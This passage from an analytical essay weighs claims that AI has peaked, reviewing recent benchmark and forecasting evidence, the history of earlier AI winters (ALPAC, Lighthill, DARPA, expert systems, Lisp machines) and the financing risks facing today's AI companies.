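The large difference in scores between the two setups led to an argument about what the score measures. Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the difference to the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On one game, no leading model got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

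Constantin's objection is a good reason not to credit the model alone with the 99.9 per cent score. But the adapted harness supplies memory, which human players also have, and does not supply the rules of the game. Even the standard score of 62.7 per cent would be hard to explain if AI had stopped gaining abilities beyond familiar games.

Smaller systems did well too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an ARC Prize entry built on a free language model. Its agents try a few actions, form a hypothesis about the rules and test it. They save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, so they can keep learning after the model's working memory fills up. The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard, running for nine hours on one GPU with no internet access.

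AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games to learn Go. Frieder's agents learn each new game while playing it, without any change to the model's weights. This is much nearer to what Grefenstette asked for in 2020. However, the agents can learn a new game from little data only because the underlying language model, which has 176 billion parameters, had already been trained on a huge amount of data.

### How the forecasts fared

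Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated it most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

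AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median guess was that AI would not solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. The Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, was proved 28 years earlier than that. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. He had also forecast a score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, about a third of the actual score in September. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was among the few who predicted the advance, in a July 2025 forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

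Todd's review starts in 2025, so it does not directly assess the predictions of 2020. It also relies heavily on benchmarks, which are easier to score than usefulness. Still, it is evidence against a common explanation for the mood of 2020, that experts close to the field are usually carried away by hype, because the most recent errors were mostly underestimates of progress.

Very bold forecasts did fail. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of extremely fast AI progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the loudest public predictions, and by August four of the five it had settled were wrong. These included Geoffrey Hinton's expectation that AI would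 make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A list of the loudest predictions will contain many bad ones, so it is a poor measure of forecasters in general, but it does support Bengio's remark about overhyping.

### What the sceptics got right

The successes at Go and poker were not a peak, since AI gained major new abilities within a year of the BBC's survey and has kept gaining them. But several of the doubts behind the idea of a peak were sound. Victory at Go did not lead directly to general intelligence, and the programs that came closest to it were built differently. Marcus was right that deep learning needed something added to it, though it remained the foundation. The Transformer already existed in 2017, and training it at a much larger scale took AI further than Marcus expected before reasoning models arrived.

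The worry that the victories were fragile also proved justified. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a leading Go program that uses AlphaGo Zero's approach and is far better than any human in ordinary play. He exploited a weakness that another program had found: KataGo failed to detect when an opponent was slowly encircling a large group of its stones, a plan that a beginner would see through.

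Newer systems still have uneven abilities. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol at first did badly at simple puzzle games, even though it had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks of points and lines. Progress has been fastest where a computer can score the result, as in proofs and programs. But when Epoch AI tested research ability by having models invent a new training method, the models mistook chance variation for improvement.

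AI's effects on everyday life have also come more slowly than its gains in ability. Todd expected no large effect on GDP or employment by this point, and there has been none. AI assisted with only 5.7 per cent of work tasks at the end of 2025, although that was more than the 4 per cent most forecasters had expected.

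## What caused the earlier AI winters

The fifth premise is that disappointment will cut AI's funding as it did before. Holloway thought the earlier busts had generally tracked the progress of processors. Writers usually count two AI winters, one from about 1974 to 1980 and another that began in 1987. The collapse of machine translation research after 1966 is a smaller case. Chip progress did not slow before any of them. Moore's yearly doubling was still under way in the mid-1960s. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and its 486 had 1.2 million in 1989, a doubling every two years. Computers still played a part in these episodes, and in the 1980s part of the trouble was that chips improved so fast.

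### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Research on machine translation grew quickly after January 1954, when Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated 49 hand-picked Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words. The American government wanted to keep up with Soviet science, and researchers hoped to produce English indistinguishable from an American scientist's. The Defense Department, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the CIA paid for the work. In 1964 they had the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to assess it.

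ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) puts federal spending on machine translation at $19.8 million over about ten years, with $11.9 million from the Defense Department, $6.6 million from the NSF and $1.3 million from the CIA. The committee concluded that no machine could translate general scientific text without human editing, or would be able to soon. After eight years of work, Georgetown's project still needed editors, and its edited translations took slightly longer and cost more than human translations. In one test, people who read physics papers in unedited machine translation read 21 per cent more slowly than people given a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower.

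The committee also saw little need for the technology. The government spent only about $13 million a year on translation of every kind. One federal service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month.

A faster computer would not have rescued the Air Force's translation centre, which ran the largest system. Its computer got through about 7,500 Russian words an hour, but a finished document took 109 days on average. The work cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, not counting the equipment. Human editing and page layout made up 71 per cent of that, or about $26. The federal translation service charged $16 per 1,000 English words, so the Air Force would have lost on price even if computing had been free and instant. (An English version has somewhat more words than its Russian original, but not enough to close the gap.)

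Victor Yngve, a translation researcher at MIT, wrote that the field had come up against "a semantic barrier", because a machine would have to understand a text to translate it well. He did not expect hardware to be the obstacle. He told Pierce that if fully automatic translation proved possible at all, rapid advances in computers would make it economical.

ALPAC did not recommend ending research. Pierce proposed spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. This was more than the government's average yearly spending on machine translation. According to a letter printed with the report, he gave a figure because some people feared that the report, read alone, might end support for computational linguistics too. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, judges that the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty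 years. A decline may already have begun, since the Air Force, the largest sponsor, spent $2.0 million in fiscal 1964 and $0.7 million in fiscal 1965.

### The Lighthill report

In Britain the cuts followed a survey by James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge who had never worked in AI. The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and its chairman wanted an outsider's view. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The council published his survey with four replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

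Lighthill thought that advanced automation and computer models of the brain and nervous system had achieved respectable results, though fewer than people had hoped. He thought the general research meant to connect these two fields had failed. He called this research "building robots", and it included programs for vision, language and problem solving. He wrote that large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted", and that the best chess programs played like experienced amateurs at an English county club. Meanwhile, respected scientists were still writing to him that machines might have an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and surpass human intelligence by 2000.

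Lighthill gave no costed recommendations, but his report had a severe effect. Its online edition describes a "massive loss of confidence in AI" in the British academic establishment that lasted almost a decade. Research continued at a few universities, including Edinburgh and Sussex. Large-scale funding returned only in 1983 with the government's £350 million Alvey programme, which covered AI and other computing research.

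The survey was less independent than it appeared. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) notes that the council was worried about costs and gave Lighthill "quite a strong steer" on what it expected him to find. That account draws on Agar's *What is science for?* (2020), which traces Lighthill's criticisms to his career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), writing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh.

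AI researchers objected to Lighthill's methods. Michie complained that Lighthill had read the leading Americans but had not asked for their opinions, and McCarthy pointed out in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that Lighthill named many authors but no specific papers. But Lighthill's criticism had some substance. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, largely agreed with it, and Stuart Sutherland, who defended basic AI research, thought much of the British work was about seven years behind that of the main American laboratories.

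Computers came up in the replies because British researchers wanted to import an American machine, the PDP-10. Michie explained that they wanted it mainly for the AI software that American laboratories wrote for it, which nobody in Britain could run without one. Faster progress in chips would not have solved this problem of money and compatibility.

### The American defence cuts

In the 1960s the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, without competitive review or a commitment to deliver anything specific. Congress ended this arrangement for reasons that had little to do with AI. During the Vietnam War many people worried about the military's influence over universities, and the 1969 Mansfield Amendment required defence research to have a direct military purpose.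 Haigh dates the ban on undirected research at ARPA to 1973.

DARPA also lost patience with particular projects. In 1971 it began a five-year programme on understanding speech, hoping for a system that could respond to a pilot's voice. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built one that recognised spoken English, but only if the speaker put the words in certain orders. In 1974 DARPA cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford in the 1970s, later told the writer Daniel Crevier that researchers had promised more in each proposal because they felt they couldn't promise less than in the last. He said people at DARPA talked of teaching some researchers a lesson by cutting their $2 million-a-year contracts to almost nothing.

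It is unclear how much DARPA's total spending on AI fell. Ron Ohlander, a DARPA manager, discussed the cuts at a 1984 conference panel, printed as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). He had not been at the agency at the time of the cuts, but colleagues had told him that it gave up the speech programme to make room for new projects and kept most of its AI research intact. Ohlander had an interest in reassuring the audience, while Moravec described the experience of the laboratories that lost money. Both accounts could be true if the cuts fell on a few large contracts.

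### Weak computers or too many possibilities

In 1976, Moravec argued that computers were still millions of times too weak for intelligence. He compared the problem to flight, where an aircraft with too little horsepower cannot take off, however good its design. Lighthill also noted that telling everyday objects apart took a great deal of computer time, and that a large computer was just sufficient for a slow conversation about toy blocks. But he doubted that faster machines would help much, because of what he called the combinatorial explosion.

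Combinatorial explosion happens when a program searches through sequences of choices. With b options at each step, looking d steps ahead means examining about b^d sequences. A computer k times as fast can look only log k ÷ log b steps further ahead in the same time. In chess, a player has about 35 legal moves on average, so looking ahead by one more player's turn takes about 35 times the work. If computers double in speed every two years, they take about ten years to become 35 times as fast.

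The table shows how much extra speed helps in chess. The last column assumes alpha-beta pruning, which Michie listed among AI's achievements in his reply. Pruning skips lines of play that cannot change the program's decision, and at best reduces the work from b^d to b^(d/2).

| Increase in computer speed | Years, at a doubling every two years | Extra half-moves, full search | Extra half-moves, best-case pruning |
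|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1,000× | 20 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000× | 40 | 3.9 | 7.8 |

At best, pruning lets a program that looks 6 half-moves ahead look 12 ahead on the same computer. Without pruning, looking 12 ahead would require a computer about 1.8 billion (35⁶) times as fast, which would take more than 60 years of doublings in computer speed. Lighthill's arithmetic was sound, and better methods were a more promising way to deal with the combinatorial explosion than faster computers.

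Looking a few half-moves further ahead still made chess programs much stronger. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, using special chips that examined about 200 million positions a second. Like the programs Lighthill had described, it judged positions largely by rules that drew on human knowledge of chess, but it was vastly faster.

Moravec's argument fits vision better than chess. The work of finding edges in an image grows in proportion to the number of pixels, so a computer 1,000 times as fast can process 1,000 times as many pixels in the same time. Moravec later estimated that matching the human retina would take about a billion operations per second, roughly ten times what the fastest supercomputer of 1976 could do. Neural networks made great progress in vision once researchers had GPUs to train them on.

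Neither man's argument depends on a slowdown in chip progress. Moravec's was about how much computing power researchers had, which was growing quickly. It helps explain why the programs of the 1970s fell short, but he blamed DARPA's contract cuts on exaggerated promises. The size and price of computers also made AI easier to cut. Haigh counts them among the reasons the field relied on a handful of government sponsors, along with its concentration in a few laboratories and its lack of products to sell. Cheaper chips reduced that dependence over time.

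### The 1984 panel

By 1984 funding had returned, and the conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Austin felt increasingly like a trade show. Drew McDermott of Yale opened a panel there by describing a worst case for the next five years, though he did not think it very likely. The Pentagon's new AI programme would fail because its self-driving vehicles did not work, Japan would give up its own computing project, and every start-up would go bankrupt. Researchers would then find no funding for anything connected with AI and would rename their projects. McDermott said that some people called this the "AI Winter".

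Roger Schank, also of Yale, said that large companies were setting up AI groups and staffing many of them with people who had read a book on the subject. When these groups produced less than their employers expected, he said, company presidents would complain to the Secretary of Defense, whose department paid for much of the research. Popular histories often credit the panel with describing a different chain reaction, in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press and then to funders, and finally ends serious research. The printed transcript contains no such chain, and Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant".

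The others were more confident. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had designed a very successful AI system for business, did not see why disappointed customers would withdraw their support. He expected them to learn what the technology could do and be content with something useful. Ohlander predicted that some companies would fail but that government funding would continue and probably grow. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University hoped for an "AI dusk", a milder decline that would leave researchers in peace.

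None of the panellists worried that computers would improve too slowly. Chandrasekaran warned instead against believing that faster machines running tens of thousands of rules would be enough. Three years before the market collapsed, a man from a large company told the audience that his group of four was already trying to drop the term "AI".

### Expert systems and Strategic Computing

Most of the companies at the conference sold or used expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. Engineers wrote the rules after interviewing specialists, such as doctors or geologists. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the best-known advocate, claimed that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules could equal a human expert. By 1985 companies around the world were spending over $1 billion a year on AI, most of it on in-house AI departments.

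The standard success story was XCON, which John McDermott had designed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It worked out which parts a customer's order needed, and began with 480 rules. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh reports DEC's boast that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Other accounts put the savings at $40 million over six years.

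The difference matters because expert systems were expensive to maintain. Each change in DEC's products required new rules, and the rules could interact in unexpected ways. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical employees looking after its expert systems. If each cost $100,000 a year, the total was about $6 million a year. That is small compared with savings of $40 million a year, but it would consume nearly all of a $40 million saving spread over six years. Most companies had less to gain than DEC. Many found that they had to hire new experts to maintain the software, and a shortage of specialists had pushed up wages.

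Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both came out of university and industrial laboratories at about the same time, and start-ups sold both to large companies. Databases became a huge business, with Oracle as the best-known example. Both technologies benefited from the same general progress in computers, so hardware does not explain why only expert systems failed.

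DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which began in 1983, is a government example of the same pattern. Its historians, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, put its cost at about $1 billion over ten years. DARPA assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale military use once hardware improved, and it paid for faster computers as well as AI. The computers did get faster, but DARPA lost confidence in AI. At the end of 1987 it abandoned its plan for a self-driving land vehicle, and it redirected its computing research towards high-performance machines for numerical work. The Reagan administration's budget cuts also contributed.

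Schank was right that companies would become disappointed, but there is little sign that complaints from business leaders caused DARPA's cuts. DARPA had its own failed projects to judge by. John McDermott's optimism was the greater mistake, because many customers stopped buying expert systems after learning what they could do.

### Lisp machines and Japan's Fifth Generation

Around 1980, many AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, which ran slowly on ordinary computers. A Lisp program checks the type of each piece of data as it runs and automatically frees memory it no longer needs, which takes many extra steps on a normal processor. Two companies that grew out of MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold expensive workstations whose processors did much of this work in hardware.

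General-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others quickly caught up with Lisp machines. Suppose a Lisp machine runs Lisp four times as fast as a workstation when it comes out. If workstations double in speed every two years, they match it after four years. To stay ahead, the Lisp machine company must keep designing new processors and recover the cost from a few thousand customers, while the makers of ordinary chips can spread theirs over a far larger market. Software companies such as Lucid made matters worse for Lisp machine makers by selling good versions of Lisp for ordinary machines.

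In 1987 the market for Lisp machines collapsed, and an industry worth about half a billion dollars disappeared within roughly a year. Most of the Lisp companies had failed by the early 1990s. Rapid progress in chips was a direct cause, and a slowdown would have given Lisp machine makers such as Symbolics more time. Researchers who wanted to run Lisp were better off because they could now use cheaper machines, but the suppliers' failure added to the impression that AI as a whole was a bad investment.

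Japan's Fifth Generation project had a similar problem. In 1981 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry reportedly set aside $850 million for computers that could hold conversations, translate languages, interpret pictures and reason. Feigenbaum presented the project as a threat to American industry, and it helped inspire Strategic Computing, Alvey and the European programme ESPRIT. The Japanese researchers built parallel machines specialised for logical reasoning, but ordinary processors became faster. The project ended in 1992, having spent more than $400 million without reaching its most ambitious goals.

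The slump that followed was long, at least in the United States and Britain. Haigh finds that by 2010 English-language books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak in the late 1980s. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010. Some research continued under other names, including machine learning and pattern recognition, much as Drew McDermott had imagined.

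### Whether there was a first AI winter

Haigh accepts that there was an AI winter in the late 1980s but argues that there was none in the 1970s. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). SIGART had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Its membership grew by about 19 per cent a year before the report and 23 per cent a year after it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 per cent between 1969 and 1978.

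Other evidence supports this. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. Use of the term "artificial intelligence" in books rose steadily through the 1970s, and in 1979 researchers founded the AAAI. Haigh suspects that the idea of a first winter comes more from online summaries than from historical research. The researchers who later gave speeches and wrote memoirs came from the laboratories that lost DARPA money, so their experience shaped how AI researchers remember the decade.

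But SIGART's membership measures interest in AI, and the case for a winter rests mainly on funding. A student or programmer could join for a small fee even if no agency would pay for a large AI project. Haigh concedes that the elite laboratories may have suffered, and he gives no figures for total funding over time, which would show whether other sources made up for DARPA's cuts. The damage is harder to dispute in Britain, where the main funding body had lost confidence.

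If a winter requires a sharp fall in both funding and interest, Britain had one in the 1970s and American machine translation perhaps had one from 1966, but AI worldwide probably did not have one in this period. Interest in the field as a whole was growing fast, and the evidence that funding fell comes from particular countries, agencies and laboratories.

### How much so few cases can show

That leaves one widely accepted winter and two narrower collapses. Exaggerated promises preceded all three, so most accounts blame those promises. Even if the three were independent, this would be weak evidence of a general rule. If only 37 per cent of all winters followed exaggerated promises, there would still be a 5 per cent chance that all three of these did (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). With a single case, the share could be as low as 5 per cent by the same standard.

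The cases are not independent, either. Lighthill cited the American review of machine translation as evidence against AI. The Japanese project helped to start the British, European and American programmes of the 1980s, so funding in some of the cases rose together for the same reason. DARPA was the most important sponsor in two of the decades and cut funding in both. A few government agencies made these cuts, whereas large companies pay for most AI today.

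Looking only at winters also leaves out the times when exaggeration did no obvious harm. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within 25 years machines would be able to take over any human function in an organisation, and generous funding followed for most of the decade. Schank told the 1984 panel, at a conference full of investors, that he had once expected to solve his research problems in ten years and had not. Broken promises are clearly not enough to cause a winter, though they may be necessary for one.

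Comparing countries gives limited evidence about the causes. Haigh notes that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Korean researchers could buy much the same computers as American researchers, so hardware cannot by itself explain why funding rose in South Korea and fell in the United States. Decisions by governments and companies explain the difference more easily.

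The three cases refute Holloway's claim about the past, because AI funding fell while processors were improving rapidly. They don't show how a slowdown in chips would affect AI, because none occurred in those decades. The closest thing to a test is the deep learning boom, which began in 2012, after clock speeds had stopped rising. But GPUs were still improving quickly, so this case doesn't show how investors would react if the chips used for AI stopped getting better.

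## What could bring a new AI winter

Slower progress, a plateau in what AI systems can do, and a crash in share prices or lending can each happen without an AI winter, though people often confuse them with one.

### Four events that people confuse

The table gives a possible test for each event. The test for investment uses a threshold from Erich Grunewald, an AI governance researcher, who defined an AI winter as a halving of investment in a forecast he made in March 2023. The other thresholds are only illustrations.

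| Event | What happens | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Slower progress | AI systems gain less ability each year than before | The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises 6 points a year instead of 14 |
| Plateau | AI systems gain little new ability for years | The best score hardly moves for three years |
| Crash | AI share prices fall steeply, or lenders withdraw | AI shares lose half their value within a year |
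| Winter | Funding and interest fall sharply and stay low | Yearly AI investment falls by half and stays there for three years |

The dot-com crash is hard to classify as a winter because funding for internet companies fell sharply but interest in the internet did not. The Nasdaq Composite, an index made up largely of technology shares, lost 78 per cent of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. American venture capital investment fell about as far, from roughly $105 billion in 2000 to $20 billion in 2003. Yet the number of internet users more than doubled between 2000 and 2005.

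Grunewald's threshold of a halving is also easier to reach after a boom. The large cloud companies' capital spending is about $777 billion in 2026. Half of that is $389 billion, slightly less than they spent in 2025 and two and a half times what they spent in 2023. A halving would therefore undo little more than one year's growth and would resemble the earlier winters only if it lasted.

Even if spending on chips fell by half and stayed there, AI would have room to progress. If the amount of AI compute added each year has been growing 2.5-fold, and last year's additions count as 1 unit, the existing stock is 1 + 1/2.5 + 1/2.5² + … ≈ 1.67 units. If spending then halves and price-performance stops improving, companies add 0.5 units a year, and after three years the stock is 1.9 times as large ((1.67 + 1.5) ÷ 1.67). If price-performance instead keeps rising 49 per cent a year, the stock more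 than triples. Other companies would take over most of the chips of those that went bankrupt. But some chips would wear out, and companies in trouble might dismiss the researchers who find better methods, so progress would probably slow by more than one would expect from these figures.

Self-driving cars are an example of disappointment without a collapse in funding. They arrived much later than their makers promised, and public interest declined, but Grunewald found little sign that investment had fallen. It exceeded $12 billion in 2021, more than the yearly average of the previous decade.

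### From slower chips to a cut in funding

Slower improvement in chips could lead to an AI winter in four steps: each gain in AI costs more, developers achieve smaller gains, the results disappoint investors, and investors cut funding. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

When chips improve more slowly, training is more expensive than it would otherwise be. If price-performance rises 49 per cent a year and methods become 2.8 times as efficient each year, the cost of training a model to a given level falls by 76 per cent a year. If chips stopped improving, it would still fall by 64 per cent. The difference would be larger if most efficiency gains depend on growing compute, as Gundlach and colleagues argue. These figures apply to matching an old result. A new record usually takes more compute than the last one, so its cost can rise even while old results get cheaper.

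Higher costs lead to smaller gains only if developers can neither spend more nor find another way to improve their models. They did both after 2018, when growth in training compute slowed, and AI kept advancing, but that one success doesn't guarantee they could do it again. If growth in training compute fell to the old pace of Moore's law, the earlier rough calculation suggests that a year's progress would take between 21 months and four years.

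OpenAI's recent trouble offers some evidence that a disappointing model can hurt revenue. According to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), the company's annualised revenue (recent revenue extended to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 per cent below its target. This was partly because GPT-6.2 was poorly received. OpenAI was also struggling to raise $20 billion from investors, even though it had lowered both the amount and the valuation it sought.

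But GPT-6.2 Astra had also reached 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapted setup, so AI had not hit a plateau. Customers had other good models, and one early tester recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over Astra for coding. OpenAI's experience is a poor guide to what would happen if slow chips held back every developer equally, because customers would then have no better model to switch to.

Slower progress could even help profits, because a company whose model stayed among the best for three years would have longer to earn back its cost and could spend less on a successor. But cheaper rivals catch up sooner when the leaders slow down. In *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) already says the most obvious reason AI companies may never earn back their spending is competition from Chinese models, which are less powerful but good enough for many businesses.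 MIRI estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model falls at least 16-fold a year. If that is right, a leader that stopped improving would soon have to cut its prices. Competition from cheaper models seems the most plausible way for a chip slowdown to disappoint investors, because it does not require customers to lose interest in AI.

The more companies need outside money, the more easily disappointed investors can force them to make deep cuts. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle did not collectively spend more than their operations brought in until the autumn of 2026. If lenders refused them all new credit, they could still pay for almost as much construction as they do now by putting nearly all their cash into it. For spending to fall by half, their executives would have to decide that AI was not worth the money. Shareholders might press them to do so. The companies'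 income would also shrink in a crash, since some of it comes from AI companies that rent their computers.

OpenAI is much more exposed. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year. A person familiar with its finances told Fortune that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last just under three years at that rate.

Long contracts delay spending cuts but make a failure more damaging. Anthropic has promised to pay $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Some of the contracts require it to pay even for capacity it does not use. About $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, which leaves an average of about $117 billion a year after the first year. Anthropic's annualised revenue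 was $81 billion at the end of October, so it would have to rise by 45 per cent to equal these payments, before salaries and other costs. That increase is small for a company whose revenue grew ninefold in ten months. If revenue stayed flat, though, Anthropic would need investors' money to cover the payments, and the losses could spread to the suppliers that built data centres for it.

### How today's funding differs from the 1970s and 1980s

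In the 1970s AI research depended on a handful of government agencies for funding. By the 1980s it had paying customers, but a winter came when many of them stopped buying, so having customers is not enough to prevent another winter.

AI use and revenue are on a very different scale now. At least 700 million people a week were using leading AI systems by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and the number has since passed a billion. Anthropic earned at least $100,000 from each of more than 11,900 customers in the year to September. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026.

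The latest figures for the two companies add up to about $131 billion. Growth has slowed at both. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose about sevenfold in the first seven months of the year, to a reported $65 billion, and then by 25 per cent in the next three. At that slower rate, it would still rise 2.4-fold in a year.

Annualised revenue is an informal measure that each company calculates in its own way, and it can exaggerate a good month. Anthropic's accounts are consistent with its annualised figures, however. It took in $17 billion from July to September, a rate of $68 billion a year, which falls between the annualised figures for July and October. Customers are clearly paying large sums, but the two companies' combined annualised revenue is only about a sixth of what the cloud companies spend on buildings and equipment in a year. The comparison is a little unfair, because the equipment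 lasts for several years and also serves other customers.

Borrowing covers a growing part of the difference. The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, and roughly two-fifths of the cloud companies' capital spending. The industry as a whole, including chip makers and data-centre operators, is borrowing more than the British government. The Bank expects the industry's borrowing needs to rise again in 2027.

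*Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports a broader count of just over $4 trillion in obligations for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX, including existing debt, leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment. These obligations are not losses, and the companies will pay many of them over a decade or more.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In a hypothetical circular deal, a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue, although no outside customer has paid anything. If the developer fails, the cloud company loses both its investment and a large customer. Lenders who relied on the reported revenue may then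 withdraw from other AI companies too.

The laboratories that lost their DARPA contracts in the 1970s were not tied to other institutions by debt as AI companies are today, so research shrank but banks and pension funds did not lose money. Today's companies have far more sources of funding, which makes a complete collapse less likely. But those sources depend on one another, and several could stop providing money at the same time.

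### The case that a bust is near

In late October, Krugman cited a projection that the AI build-out will become the largest investment boom in American history as a share of GDP, and predicted that this "will not happen". He expects companies to postpone or cancel many projects because lenders are growing wary and the public hates data centres. The price of insurance against default has soared since the summer for several AI companies, especially CoreWeave, and Oracle is also under strain. New York State has introduced a one-year moratorium on large new data centres, and more local governments are refusing permits.

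Events in November seemed to support him. After midterm voters backed limits on data centres, AI shares fell so far that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost 4.4 per cent (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) also describes shares tied to data centres as central to the losses. On 20 November Nvidia's shares fell 14 per cent, and the Nasdaq-100, which consists largely of technology companies, was briefly more than 20 per cent below its recent high (Inquisitr, *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off*, 2026). On 4 December the news about OpenAI's revenue helped push CoreWeave's shares down another 12 per cent.

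The investor Ruchir Sharma argued in Foreign Affairs in October that AI shows four kinds of excess at once: shares cost too much, investors own too many of them, companies build too much, and they borrow too much. According to 虎嗅网's summary, *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), Sharma estimates that leases and other hidden debts will add about $3 trillion over the next decade. He also argues that the American government's deficit, at more than 6 per cent of GDP, supports over half of company profits. He thinks the boom will end when bond investors demand higher interest and money becomes scarce.

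Economists at Cambridge and London Business School used a language model to search 170 years of The Economist for signs of speculation. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, they put the probability of an AI bubble at 97 per cent in September 2026, compared with 94 per cent before the dot-com crash. The economists warn that the press often "cries wolf". Their figure is also only the probability that a bubble exists, so it doesn't show when the bubble would end or whether funding would stay low afterwards.

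The best reply to Krugman's claim about money is that investors were still willing to provide it. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November, during the slump, and raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. That sum alone would cover Anthropic's computing commitments for the following year. In early December its shares were 45 per cent above their initial price. Investors who hesitate to fund OpenAI but pay a premium for Anthropic are choosing between companies rather than giving up on AI.

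Sharma's trigger is plausible, since the Bank of England reports that government bond yields are near two-decade highs in several advanced economies. The Bank also thinks AI investment may be helping to push interest rates up, so the boom could help end itself. But an extra percentage point of interest on $305 billion of bonds costs only about $3 billion a year, which the largest companies could easily pay. The greater danger is that lenders stop lending to weaker borrowers. The Bank found that, up to late November, the shocks had spread little from one market to another.

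Neither Krugman nor Sharma predicts a full AI winter. Krugman doubts that lack of money and public opposition would stop AI investment completely, and hopes that a slowdown would let the bubble deflate gently. Sharma expects most of the roughly 70,000 AI start-ups to fail or merge while a few survivors continue developing the technology, as happened after earlier bubbles. Their case for a crash, or at least a long pause in spending growth, is strong. It rests on debt, doubtful profits and politics, not on slow progress in chips.

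### Causes that have nothing to do with chips

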